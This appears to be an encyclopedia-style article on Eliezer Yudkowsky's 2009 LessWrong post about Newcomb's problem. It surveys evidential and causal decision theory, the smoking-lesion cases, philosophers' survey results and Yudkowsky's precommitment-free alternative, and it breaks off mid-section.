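# "Newcomb's Problem standard positions" (Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong, 2009)

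## The post, its author and the puzzle behind it

*Newcomb's Problem standard positions* is a 71-word post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. It was published at 17:05 UTC on 6 April 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality that had opened a few weeks earlier. The post concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice over which philosophers have disagreed in print since 1969. It links to a doctoral dissertation by Marion Ledwig for the standard positions rather than setting them out itself. In a closing parenthesis, Yudkowsky declines to join either of the two main schools and announces a view of his own, without arguing for it or naming it.

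The post attracted little attention. In April 2026, LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem* tag page listed it with 7 points (the balance of readers' votes for and against) and 23 comments, while Yudkowsky's long essay of January 2008, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, had 166 points and 620 comments. The interesting part of the post is its parenthesis, where Yudkowsky announced a view four months before he began to publish its ingredients.

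### Newcomb's problem

A predictor, which LessWrong's writers call Omega, sets two boxes in front of a person: a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. Omega has since left, so nothing the person does now can change what is in the boxes. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

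That gives four possible payoffs.

| | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Person one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Person two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more. Game theorists call the reasoning for two-boxing the dominance principle, which is that a player should take an option that is better whatever the other party has done. But if Omega is usually right, nearly everyone ends up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the people in the top left are much richer.

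One can put the second thought in terms of expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose that dollars measure value and that Omega is right with probability p, whichever choice the person makes. Then:

- one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

At p = 0.99, the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They are equal at p = 0.5005, so with these stakes Omega only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss for one-boxing to come out ahead.

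Expected utility can also be calculated with a fixed probability, q, that the opaque box is full, because the box is already full or empty whatever the person now does. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth more for every value of q. This restates the dominance argument in terms of expected utility. Both camps can therefore claim to maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

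Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, think this observation dissolves the puzzle. In the one-boxer's calculation, the joint probability of the person's choice y and Omega's prediction g is P(g | y)P(y), with Omega's accuracy fixing the first factor. In the two-boxer's calculation, it is P(y)P(g), with choice and prediction independent. Wolpert and Benford argue that these describe different games and that the story is too imprecise to settle which one the person is playing, so no two principles of rational choice really conflict. But probably few two-boxers would accept this. A two-boxer can grant that choice and prediction are correlated, and even expect to leave with only $1,000, and still hold that a correlation the person cannot influence is no reason to take only one box. One-boxers and two-boxers would then still disagree about how to choose even if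 the probabilities were fully specified.

Some smaller stipulations rule out ways of avoiding the question. In the 2008 essay, the transparent box vanishes if it is left behind, so nobody can come back for it. According to the tag page, Newcomb himself had Omega leave the opaque box empty for anyone who tried to decide by flipping a coin. Nozick, as Wolpert and Benford point out, required only a highly accurate predictor, not a perfect one, which keeps time travel and backward causation out of the problem.

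The puzzle takes its name from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, as the University of Notre Dame's teaching notes on *Newcomb's problem* explain. Newcomb came up with it in 1960 and never published it. He talked about it at length with philosophers and physicists, and it reached print through one of them, Robert Nozick, whose paper of 1969 credits him. Martin Gardner then wrote about it in *Scientific American*, and said that his second column on the subject brought in more mail than any other he had written. Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb and published papers with him, remembers that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box: why fight a God-like being? (In the 2008 essay Yudkowsky mentions an edited volume that includes "Newcomb's original essay". If Benford is right there was no such essay, and Yudkowsky probably had Nozick's paper in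 mind.)

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark about this and adds that David Bourget and David Chalmers found a similar divide in a more rigorous survey published in 2014.

### What the 71 words contain

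The post opens with a one-sentence paragraph in which Yudkowsky writes that Ledwig's dissertation "summarizes much of the existing thinking" on Newcomb's problem. Ledwig was a philosopher at the University of Konstanz in Germany, and in the dissertation, from 2000, Ledwig surveys the academic literature and also defends a position. *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, also by Ledwig, examines the principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, a principle with consequences for Newcomb's problem.

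The rest of the post is in brackets and begins "For the record". In it, Yudkowsky writes that he is neither an evidential decision theorist nor a causal decision theorist "in the current sense". An evidential decision theorist weighs each outcome by its probability given that the person performs the act. A causal decision theorist weighs it by how likely the act is to bring it about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The two theories correspond to the two sums above, so an evidential decision theorist one-boxes and a causal decision theorist two-boxes.

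The words "in the current sense" most naturally qualify only the causal half of the denial, which leaves room for a theory that is causal in some revised sense. Yudkowsky's writing that August fits this reading. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that the expected utility formula uses a counterfactual on the agent's actions (what would happen if the agent did this), not an ordinary update of probabilities. He agreed with causal decision theorists on this point, though he thought their theory loses on Newcomb's problem.

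He then describes his own view, which he calls "not easily summarized", as "reflectively consistent without need of precommitment or similar dodges". A decision rule is reflectively consistent if someone who uses it and could replace it would see no reason to. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act that one's ordinary rule would reject when the time came. The word "dodges" is aimed at causal decision theorists, who generally agree that anyone able to bind themselves to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction ought to do it.

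The parenthesis ends with "my agents", who see no need to modify their own source code or to use abnormal procedures on Newcomblike problems. A Newcomblike problem is a decision whose outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on something else correlated with the choice but not caused by it. The mention of source code is literal, since Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his field was self-modifying AI, and a program that can rewrite itself can easily precommit. He claims that a program built on his rule would not change the rule.

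In the parenthesis, Yudkowsky lists properties that a good theory would have and claims to have a theory with those properties. Readers cannot check this because the post does not include the theory. He does not even say how many boxes he would take.

### The exchange under "Formalizing Newcomb's"

The post is easier to understand alongside an argument on LessWrong that week. A user called taw had complained about the site's fascination with the problem and asked for a serious mathematical model of it, believing that none existed. The paradox disappears, taw argued, once someone specifies who moves when. If the person must choose a plan before Omega acts and stick to it, one-boxing is the best plan. If the person can depart from the plan, it is best to plan on one box and then take both, which makes Omega's prediction wrong. If Omega correctly predicts even last-minute switches, either the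 person was never free to switch or causes run backwards in time.

On 5 April, at 15:39 UTC, cousin_it (2009) took up the challenge in *Formalizing Newcomb's* by asking how Omega might work. If Omega looks into the future through a time loop, the choice causes the contents of the box, and the person should one-box. If Omega simulates the person's decision process, the person cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and should again one-box so that the original gets the million. If Omega scans the brain and predicts without simulating anything, the person could intend to build the same scanner, find out what Omega predicted and do as they please. The remaining possibility was a unique Omega, like God, that nobody can model at all. The post concludes, "I guess this one is settled, folks."

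The post drew 117 comments. In one of them, Yudkowsky wrote that he assumes Omega uses a brain scan. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general method for predicting what every possible program will do. He did not think this makes people unpredictable, because they hold such firm opinions about Newcomb's problem that their choice may not be hard to foresee. He also said that he would take only the opaque box, an answer his post does not give. Another commenter, brianm, added that the home-made scanner shows at most that Omega cannot be perfect, and that an Omega that is right 99.9999999% of the time poses the same problem.

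When a commenter asked where this applies in reality, Yudkowsky's examples included AIs that know each other's source code and Parfit's Hitchhiker. In that story, a stranded traveller's rescue depends on whether the driver believes a promise to pay later. cousin_it dismissed the hitchhiker example as a matter of precommitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling had already "analyzed to death". Yudkowsky calls this move a dodge in the post.

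Taw was still dissatisfied, and asked why "the biggest fan of the problem here" had written nothing in the thread. Yudkowsky replied that the discussion was less interesting than what he had already read in philosophy. He said a proper treatment would grow into a long series of posts presenting his general solution, "tentatively labeled 'timeless decision theory'". He called the problem difficult, controversial and solved, like the interpretation of quantum mechanics, though he admitted that some matters of mathematical representation remained. He repeated his offer to write the theory up as a PhD thesis if a university would let him skip the eight years of classes. Calling the problem solved was at the least premature, since by 20 July he had published a post called "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve".

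Vladimir Nesov, who had been working on similar questions, asked for only a short abstract of the related technical topics, with keywords and no explanations. Yudkowsky answered, "Sorry, too huge," and linked him to Ledwig's dissertation in the Konstanz university library. Nesov doubted that reading through the existing philosophy would be useful, and listed the technical questions he was thinking about, such as how one agent can represent another. Yudkowsky told him that James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* covers quite a lot of this.

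The post of 6 April, which went up about 25 hours after cousin_it's, may be this reply to Nesov promoted to the front of the site. Both have the same link, and "not easily summarized" sounds like a politer version of "too huge". But the thread shows the age of its comments only in years, so Yudkowsky may instead have posted the link first and reused it for Nesov afterwards.

Yudkowsky had already made the recommendation in his essay of 31 January 2008, where he directed people who read only online material to a PhD thesis that "summarizes the major standard positions". The post's title very likely comes from that phrase. He did not name the thesis in that sentence, but it was almost certainly Ledwig's, because in August 2009 he repeated the recommendation in nearly the same terms, telling readers who don't buy physical books that Ledwig's thesis is "a good summary" of the existing attempts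 at a decision theory. In the 2008 essay he also explained that he had not written up his own attempt because, when he started to, he found that he was writing a small book.

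## The academic positions the post points to

Yudkowsky's post links to Ledwig's dissertation. In 2009, the literature it belongs to had two main theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which use different formulas for expected utility.

### The two formulas

Write A for an act, S for a possible state of the world, and u(A & S) for the value of the outcome if the person does A and the world is in state S. Each formula sums over the states:

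- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) divided by P(A). It measures how good a sign the act is of the state. "A > S" is short for "if the person were to do A, S would be the case". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probabilities of such conditionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. They described V as an act's news value and U as its efficacy in getting the person what they want.

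Conditionals of this kind cause trouble when the outcome depends on chance. If nobody flips a coin, it may be true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. Lewis's 1981 version therefore drops these conditionals and sums over complete hypotheses about how the things the person cares about depend causally on the act. In Newcomb's problem only two of these hypotheses matter, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", and Lewis's formula gives the same answer as Stalnaker's.

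If the predictor is 99% reliable, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Dorst uses these figures in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. V, the expected value that one-boxers calculate, is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Two-boxers calculate expected utility with U. The probability q that the box would be full is the same for both acts, so two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead. A causal decision theorist who is sure of two-boxing and trusts the predictor will set q at 0.01 and so expect $11,000, the same figure as on EDT. The two camps therefore agree about what two-boxers earn, but the evidential theorist compares it with an expected $990,000 from one-boxing and the causal theorist with $10,000.

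An evidential theorist takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above ½ + T/(2M), where T is the visible prize and M is the hidden one. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes, and at these stakes it is 50.05%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* asked what people would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,500 and Omega had been right 999 times in 1,000. The threshold is then about 83%, so an evidential theorist still takes one box, expecting $1,498.50 rather than $1,001.50, though probably fewer people find that obvious.

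At the usual stakes, the predictor doesn't have to be anything like a superintelligence. Ledwig makes this point in the dissertation: "A friend who knows the decision maker well is enough." A commenter quotes the passage under *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*.

### The case for two boxes and the case for one

The dominance argument for two-boxing needs one premise besides the facts of the story. This premise, the causal dominance principle, is that a person should do the better of two acts if it turns out better in every state and the choice has no causal influence on the state.

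Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back and that a friend behind it can see its contents but cannot signal to the person choosing. Whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing, a friend who wants the person to leave richer will hope they take both boxes.

One-boxers attack the causal dominance principle. Nobody accepts dominance without some independence condition. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, and so never open a book. This goes wrong because studying raises the chance of passing. A one-boxer can say the example shows that dominance reasoning fails whenever the state is more likely given one act than given the other, as in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist will answer that the student's case is different because studying actually helps. Neither side seems able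 to persuade the other without assuming what is in dispute.

Some two-boxers also reject the principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that it is false. They still favour taking both boxes, but on a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. Two-boxing can therefore be defended without the dominance argument, which is weaker than it looks.

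The dispute can also arise without a mysterious predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the two are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's without causing it. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, pointed out that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem. An evidential theorist would cooperate, while a causal theorist would not.

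The main argument for one-boxing takes its name from the title of a paper that Lewis published in 1981, "Why Ain'cha Rich?"

1. Nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000.
2. The person has no reason to think that they are an exception.
3. So the expected return on one-boxing is far higher.
4. An act is rational only if no alternative has a higher expected return.
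5. So the person should take only the opaque box.

Causal theorists accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. "Expected return" here means the average return given the act, which is V, so premise 4 assumes EDT. They explain the one-boxers' money by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky, who does not accept this reply, illustrates it with a superintelligence that pays a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green, which would make the believers rich but still wrong. Howard Sobel argues that even an infallible predictor would not help the one-boxer, because a person who one-boxes in front of a full box would still have done better by taking both.

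But causal theorists also have trouble arguing from premises both sides accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon (2022) shows that only a follower of CDT maximises the expectation of actual value. Bacon takes this to be the basic quantity for guiding action, but a one-boxer can deny that. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* lists as an advantage of EDT that its followers never choose an act they find less desirable than an available alternative, while defenders of CDT must hold that rational people sometimes do.

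At least one prominent supporter has also given up the reply about rewarding irrationality. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at Konstanz, had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. But in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he wrote that the reply sounded "self-pitying" to him, and that a rationality that complains about rewards for irrationality must be a poor one.

### The smoking gene and the tickle defence

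One-boxers end up richer, which favors EDT, but many philosophers reject the theory because of cases like the smoking lesion. In this example, smoking is harmless, and smokers get lung cancer more often only because a certain gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. On a simple application of EDT, someone who wants to smoke should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. But abstaining would mean giving up a pleasure without changing whether the person has the gene.

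Yudkowsky prefers a version with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find it hard to forget this. In his version a gene called CGTA causes fatal throat abscesses and also a tendency to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the gene** | 89% | 99% |
| **Lacks the gene** | 8% | 11% |

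(He also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else. These cannot describe the same population as the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%.)

Suppose instead that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers, so a simple evidential theorist doesn't chew gum. A causal theorist starts from a fixed probability g of having the gene. Chewing then lowers the risk of death by 3 + 7g percentage points, so the causal theorist chews whatever the value of g. Almost everyone agrees with the causal theorist here.

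Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked in his 1969 paper how Newcomb's problem differs from the gene cases for one-boxers who would follow dominance in the latter. He conceded that dominance is less clearly right in Newcomb's problem, so he did not think the comparison settled the matter. Gibbard and Harper thought the two had the same structure. Yudkowsky's answer relies on precommitment, which would be profitable before Omega's prediction but would not change whether someone has the gene.

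In 1993 Nozick suggested combining the two theories by giving each some weight. With the figures above, someone who gives EDT a weight of 1% would one-box and chew gum, which matches most people's intuitions about the gum and many people's about the boxes. One-boxing wins if the weight on EDT is above about 0.1%, because the evidential gap of $979,000 is far larger than the causal gap of $1,000. Chewing gum wins if the weight on EDT is below about 4%. But this only works because the million is so large compared with the thousand. It doesn't identify any difference in kind between the cases, which is what Nozick had asked for.

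Defenders of EDT have a more direct answer, the "tickle" defence. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to, and a person can notice the wanting (the tickle). Once they have noticed it, they have already had the bad news, and whether they go on to smoke tells them nothing more:

P(gene | desire & smoking) = P(gene | desire & abstaining)

Suppose 80% of people who feel the urge to chew gum have CGTA, whether or not they chew. Someone who feels the urge then has a 73% chance of dying if they chew and an 81% chance if they don't, so they should now chew under EDT too.

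The defence requires people to know their own minds well. If the gene worked partly by weakening the will, so that carriers gave in more often to an equally strong desire, then giving in would still be evidence of having the gene. A person's beliefs and inclinations also shift as they deliberate, and the act may remain correlated with the state while they do. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger explains that critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that the defence is unsound. He argues that when deliberation is properly understood, the defence works for some deliberative processes, though he calls the proposal modest.

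If introspection breaks the link between smoking and the gene, it may equally break the link between one-boxing and the prediction. The defence would then answer the gene cases, but it would also make EDT's followers two-box, an awkward result for anyone drawn to EDT by the million dollars.

### Two-boxing evidentialists and one-boxing causalists

Ellery Eells accepted this consequence. Spohn sets out the argument from Eells's 1982 book. Neither the prediction nor the choice causes the other, so the correlation between them must come from a common cause. That cause can affect the choice only through the person's beliefs and desires. A person who is aware of their own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the common cause or the prediction from their choice. Two-boxing then has the higher expected utility on EDT's own formula.

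Spohn, by contrast, argued for one-boxing within CDT. His argument is easier to follow in a 1983 puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money depends only on the scan. By noon there is no longer any reason to drink, and a person who foresees this seems unable to form the intention honestly. Spohn answers that a person who really decides before midnight has also decided not to reconsider. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is a good decision because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of misery.

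He then draws the same diagram for Newcomb's problem. Where Eells has some obscure factor behind both the prediction and the person's state of mind, Spohn makes the person's decision itself the common cause, leading to the prediction along one path and to the taking of the box along another. Every arrow runs forwards in time. A causal theorist who evaluates the decision, rather than the later movement of the hand, should decide to one-box. Spohn would still advise a person with the smoking gene to smoke, since they don't decide whether they have the gene. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, he would advise them not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

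An obvious objection is that the person in Newcomb's problem hears about the boxes only after Omega has made its prediction, so their decision comes too late to have caused the prediction. Spohn replies that people can be committed to something without having thought about it, much as they believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. He thinks a rational person was going to one-box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak. If someone looks for such a commitment in themselves, finds none, and is really deciding on the spot, Spohn's diagram gives them no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

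An evidential theorist can two-box and a causal theorist can one-box, so Yudkowsky's statement that he belongs to neither school does not settle how many boxes he would take. This overlap also supports the narrow reading of his phrase "in the current sense". In 2010 he wrote that his own theory counts as a causal decision theory if the term covers any theory that uses inherently causal language. He noted there that he was not the only one dissatisfied with both schools. Andy Egan had listed problems for each in 2007 and ended by hoping for an alternative.

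### Ledwig's dissertation

The dissertation Yudkowsky recommended is about 300 pages long and covers evidential theories, causal theories and other proposals. By one reader's account, its main thesis is close to CDT and appears in a section on Newcomb's problem as a game against nature. In such a game the other side has no aims, so the person choosing treats the prediction as a fixed fact, like the weather, which would plausibly lead to dominance reasoning.

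Ledwig's shorter papers give more of the reasoning on whether people can assign probabilities to their own acts. EDT requires such probabilities because the conditional probability in its formula has P(A), the probability of the act still being decided on, in its denominator. Spohn argued in the 1970s that no adequate decision model contains them. If he was right, evidential theorists aren't entitled to their formula. Spohn, who was still a two-boxer then, thought this explained why they gave the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem.

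Spohn had several reasons. Someone who says "yes" when a friend asks whether they are coming to a party is accepting an invitation, not making a forecast. The odds at which people will bet normally show what probabilities they assign, but not when they bet on their own acts. If someone offered Spohn 30 marks to watch a certain film, he would take the money and watch it, and if they offered 5 he wouldn't, whatever he had to pay for not watching. His choice would show how much money he wanted for seeing the film, not how likely he thought he was to see it.

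Ledwig replies that the stake does matter. A person who owned little more than 10,000 marks would not risk that money to gain 30, because something might always stop them from getting to the cinema. Ledwig adds that people do not have full control over what they do. Even in perfect conditions, a marksman aiming at a moving target 100 metres away will only probably hit it. Ledwig concludes that people can assign probabilities to their acts, but only given the decision situation they are in.

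These examples show that people can be unsure whether an attempt will succeed. They bear less on Newcomb's problem, where anyone can pick up a box and the only uncertainty is about what the person will choose. A later paper by Ledwig, which van der Hoek (2006) reprinted in *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency*, includes a better objection from Wlodek Rabinowicz. He argues that even if probabilities for acts are useless for making a decision, Spohn has not shown that they do any harm. Ledwig adds that game theorists already rely on these probabilities, since they assume that players expect to choose rationally and so can predict their own choices. Rejecting Spohn's principle removes one objection to EDT but doesn't give a reason to one-box, so Ledwig can reject it and still hold a position close to CDT.

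### How philosophers divide

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 931 philosophers. Of these, 292 (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3%) towards one, and 441 (47.4%) gave some other answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 lists 1,071 responses, of which 39% favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave another answer. These percentages exclude 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, which probably explains much of the drop in other answers.

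Opinion hardly moved between the 2009 and 2020 surveys when similar departments are compared. In 2009, two-boxers made up about 60% of the philosophers who picked a side. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, gives separate figures for departments comparable to those of 2009. In these, 43% chose two boxes and 28% chose one, so two-boxers made up about 61% of those who picked a side. Their share in the full 2020 survey was lower, at about 56%, but that survey covered a wider range of departments.

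Specialists are much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists in the main 2020 sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. LessWrong's readers lean the other way. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes a collection of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which people outside professional philosophy also tended to prefer one box, by margins about as large as the philosophers' margins for two. Specialists may have moved towards two boxes because they know the arguments better, or people who already find dominance reasoning compelling may be more likely to become decision theorists. These polls can't separate the two explanations. Specialists are still debating the problem in new analyses such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

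## The third position: a rule that needs no precommitment

Yudkowsky claims that his own view is reflectively consistent and thinks that neither school's is. He explained in 2010 that an agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if it can't change its rule. A two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer is already reflectively inconsistent.

Precommitment is the usual way of coping with this. Ulysses knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The philosopher Edward McClennen pointed out that such arrangements usually use up resources, so people who need them do worse than people who would have stuck to the plan anyway. Yudkowsky calls the need for them "an expensive retreat to second-best" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

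### Before and after the prediction

Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about the boxes a day before a 99% reliable Omega makes its prediction. An unbreakable resolution to take one box would almost certainly cause Omega to fill the opaque box. The theorist expects $990,000 with the resolution and $11,000 without it, and so should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a device that enforces it. After the prediction, using the same device could only cost the theorist $1,000.

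A commenter under *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* used two stories to distinguish the two situations. In the first, a person chooses, before Omega's scan, between a robot that will open only the opaque box and a robot that will open both. In the second, the person wakes up in a room with two boxes that Omega filled after scanning a stranger. Under both EDT and CDT, the person should pick the one-box robot in the first story and take both boxes in the second. The two theories give different answers only when the robot is the person's own future self and the stranger is their past self.

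Causal theorists can deny that they are in Ulysses's position. Ulysses expects his preferences to reverse, whereas a causal theorist always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and can say that an early resolution has an effect that a late choice doesn't have. Yudkowsky sets out this reply and answers that people who one-box on the spot get the same million as people who bound themselves the day before, because Omega foresees late decisions as well as early ones. He admits that this "only thinly conceals" the original disagreement, since a causal theorist will say that only the early deciders caused their million.

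EDT has the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky shows with Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second causes one for vanilla. Everyone given the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an evidential theorist expects $900,000 from choosing chocolate and $101,000 from choosing vanilla, so they eat chocolate. If they could bind themselves before drinking, their choice would not be evidence about which soda they get. They would then expect $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate, so they would bind themselves to vanilla.

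So each theory has a problem on which its followers would pay to have their later choice fixed in advance. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is tiny, but in both problems the three one-boxers made the choice they would have wanted to precommit to, and neither EDT nor CDT predicts that pattern.

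### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Most people can't change their decision rule just by wishing for a different one, but a self-modifying program can rewrite its own. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky says that an AI built to two-box will rewrite itself to one-box if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. Its designers would then end up with a different decision rule from the one they chose. LessWrong's wiki page *Reflective Decision Theory* adds that an AI needs reflective consistency to keep a friendly set of values as it modifies itself.

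The simplest rewrite adds an exception: maximise causal expected utility, except in Newcomb's problem, where you take only the opaque box. This is probably the kind of rule Yudkowsky means by "abnormal decision procedures". Such an exception only helps with problems somebody anticipated. An agent that expects Newcomblike problems of unknown form needs a more general rule. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone can specify one formally and says that he can, but he doesn't do it there.

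A CDT agent wouldn't rewrite itself to one-box in every case. Suppose it edits its code at 7:00. If Omega scans it at 7:01, the edit causes Omega to fill the box, so the agent wants its new self to one-box. But Omega may have scanned it at 6:59 and predicted the edit. According to CDT, nothing the agent does at 7:00 can affect what Omega has already put in the box, so one-boxing would only forfeit $1,000. The agent therefore writes a successor that one-boxes after late scans and two-boxes after early ones. Omega foresees this and leaves the box empty when it scans early.

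Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor, for which the moment of its creation has "magical significance". Any agents it builds will treat the same date as significant. That suggests the successor is stable. If it is, Yudkowsky must want more than reflective consistency, because an agent can have no reason to change its rule and still lose the million whenever Omega made its observations before that date. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he calls what CDT turns into "crippled and inelegant".

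Gloria, an imaginary agent in the 2010 paper, illustrates what Yudkowsky wants. She considers how agents who make each sort of choice fare, then makes the sort that does best. In Newcomb's problem, she one-boxes. A causal agent does just as well if it is warned in advance and can bind itself to one-boxing. Gloria does better when neither agent learns of the problem until the boxes have been filled. The causal agent then thinks it is too late to change what is in them and takes both, while Gloria takes one, as Omega predicted, and gets the million.

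### Winning, and envying a choice

The 2008 essay argues for judging rules by results, and its first principle is "Rational agents should WIN." Yudkowsky proposes looking first at which agents leave with the most money, then working out from that what is reasonable. He answers the complaint that Omega rewards irrationality by saying that Omega pays for a predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it. He can imagine a being that pays people for having a certain gene, or for choosing the alphabetically last option because it comes last, but Omega gives the same million to someone who one-boxes for a silly reason as to someone who one-boxes for a good one.

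The best causal reply comes from James Joyce, whom the essay quotes at length. In his version, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 into the bank account of anyone he expects to refuse a gift of $1,000. Rachel takes the gift and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel answers that she isn't the type the psychologist expects to refuse, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because she would be wishing for Irene's options, "not sanctioning her choice".

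Yudkowsky answers that people may reasonably envy someone's genes but should never envy a mere choice. The psychologist cares only that Irene would refuse, and Rachel could refuse too, so his advice to Rachel is to "just do the act you envy."

This works only if Rachel's type and her choice are the same thing. Rachel thinks of her type as already settled, like a gene, so if her account is empty, refusing the gift leaves her with nothing. Yudkowsky thinks her type is the choice she will make, which is still up to her. The essay doesn't prove that he is right, and he says that it isn't a knockdown criticism of CDT. He also asks what the reader would do if the boxes held medicine for a dying daughter. That makes the question more vivid, but a causal theorist believes that taking both boxes gives the daughter her best chance.

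### When regret counts against a rule

Yudkowsky accepts that reflective inconsistency doesn't always show that a rule is bad. Suppose a superintelligence will kill an AI's daughter unless the AI picks a box by alphabetical order, without thinking about consequences. An AI that loves its daughter should rewrite itself to choose that way, but this doesn't mean its earlier reasoning was flawed. Consistency doesn't show that a rule is good, either. A causal decision theorist who values clear thinking above any sum of money will never want to change. Yudkowsky jokes that an agent who always picks the alphabetically first option won't change either, because no decision theory comes before "alphabetical" in the alphabet.

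He therefore counts only "decision-determined" problems, in which the payoff may depend on the sort of choice the agent makes in decisions she actually faces at some point in the problem, but on nothing else about her. Newcomb's problem qualifies if Omega responds the same way to a given choice regardless of how the agent reaches it. No theory can beat CDT on a narrower class of problems, where payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed.

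The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz challenges this sort of restriction in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but the demon has filled the opaque one only if it thinks the person would two-box in the original. Everyone takes both boxes. People disposed to two-box in the original leave with $1,001,000, while those disposed to one-box leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky's definition excludes the case because the payoff depends on a decision the person never faces. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original.

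A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that vengeful demons are rare, while people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting how that person will behave. This seems a better defence than the definition, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which problems an agent is likely to face.

### Rational irrationality

A more basic objection is that the best disposition to have may lead to irrational acts. Philosophers had argued about this since the 1980s, mostly in relation to promises. David Gauthier held that people benefit from being disposed to keep agreements with others who are similarly disposed. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier thinks it is rational for someone with this disposition to act on it, even when breaking the agreement would benefit them more.

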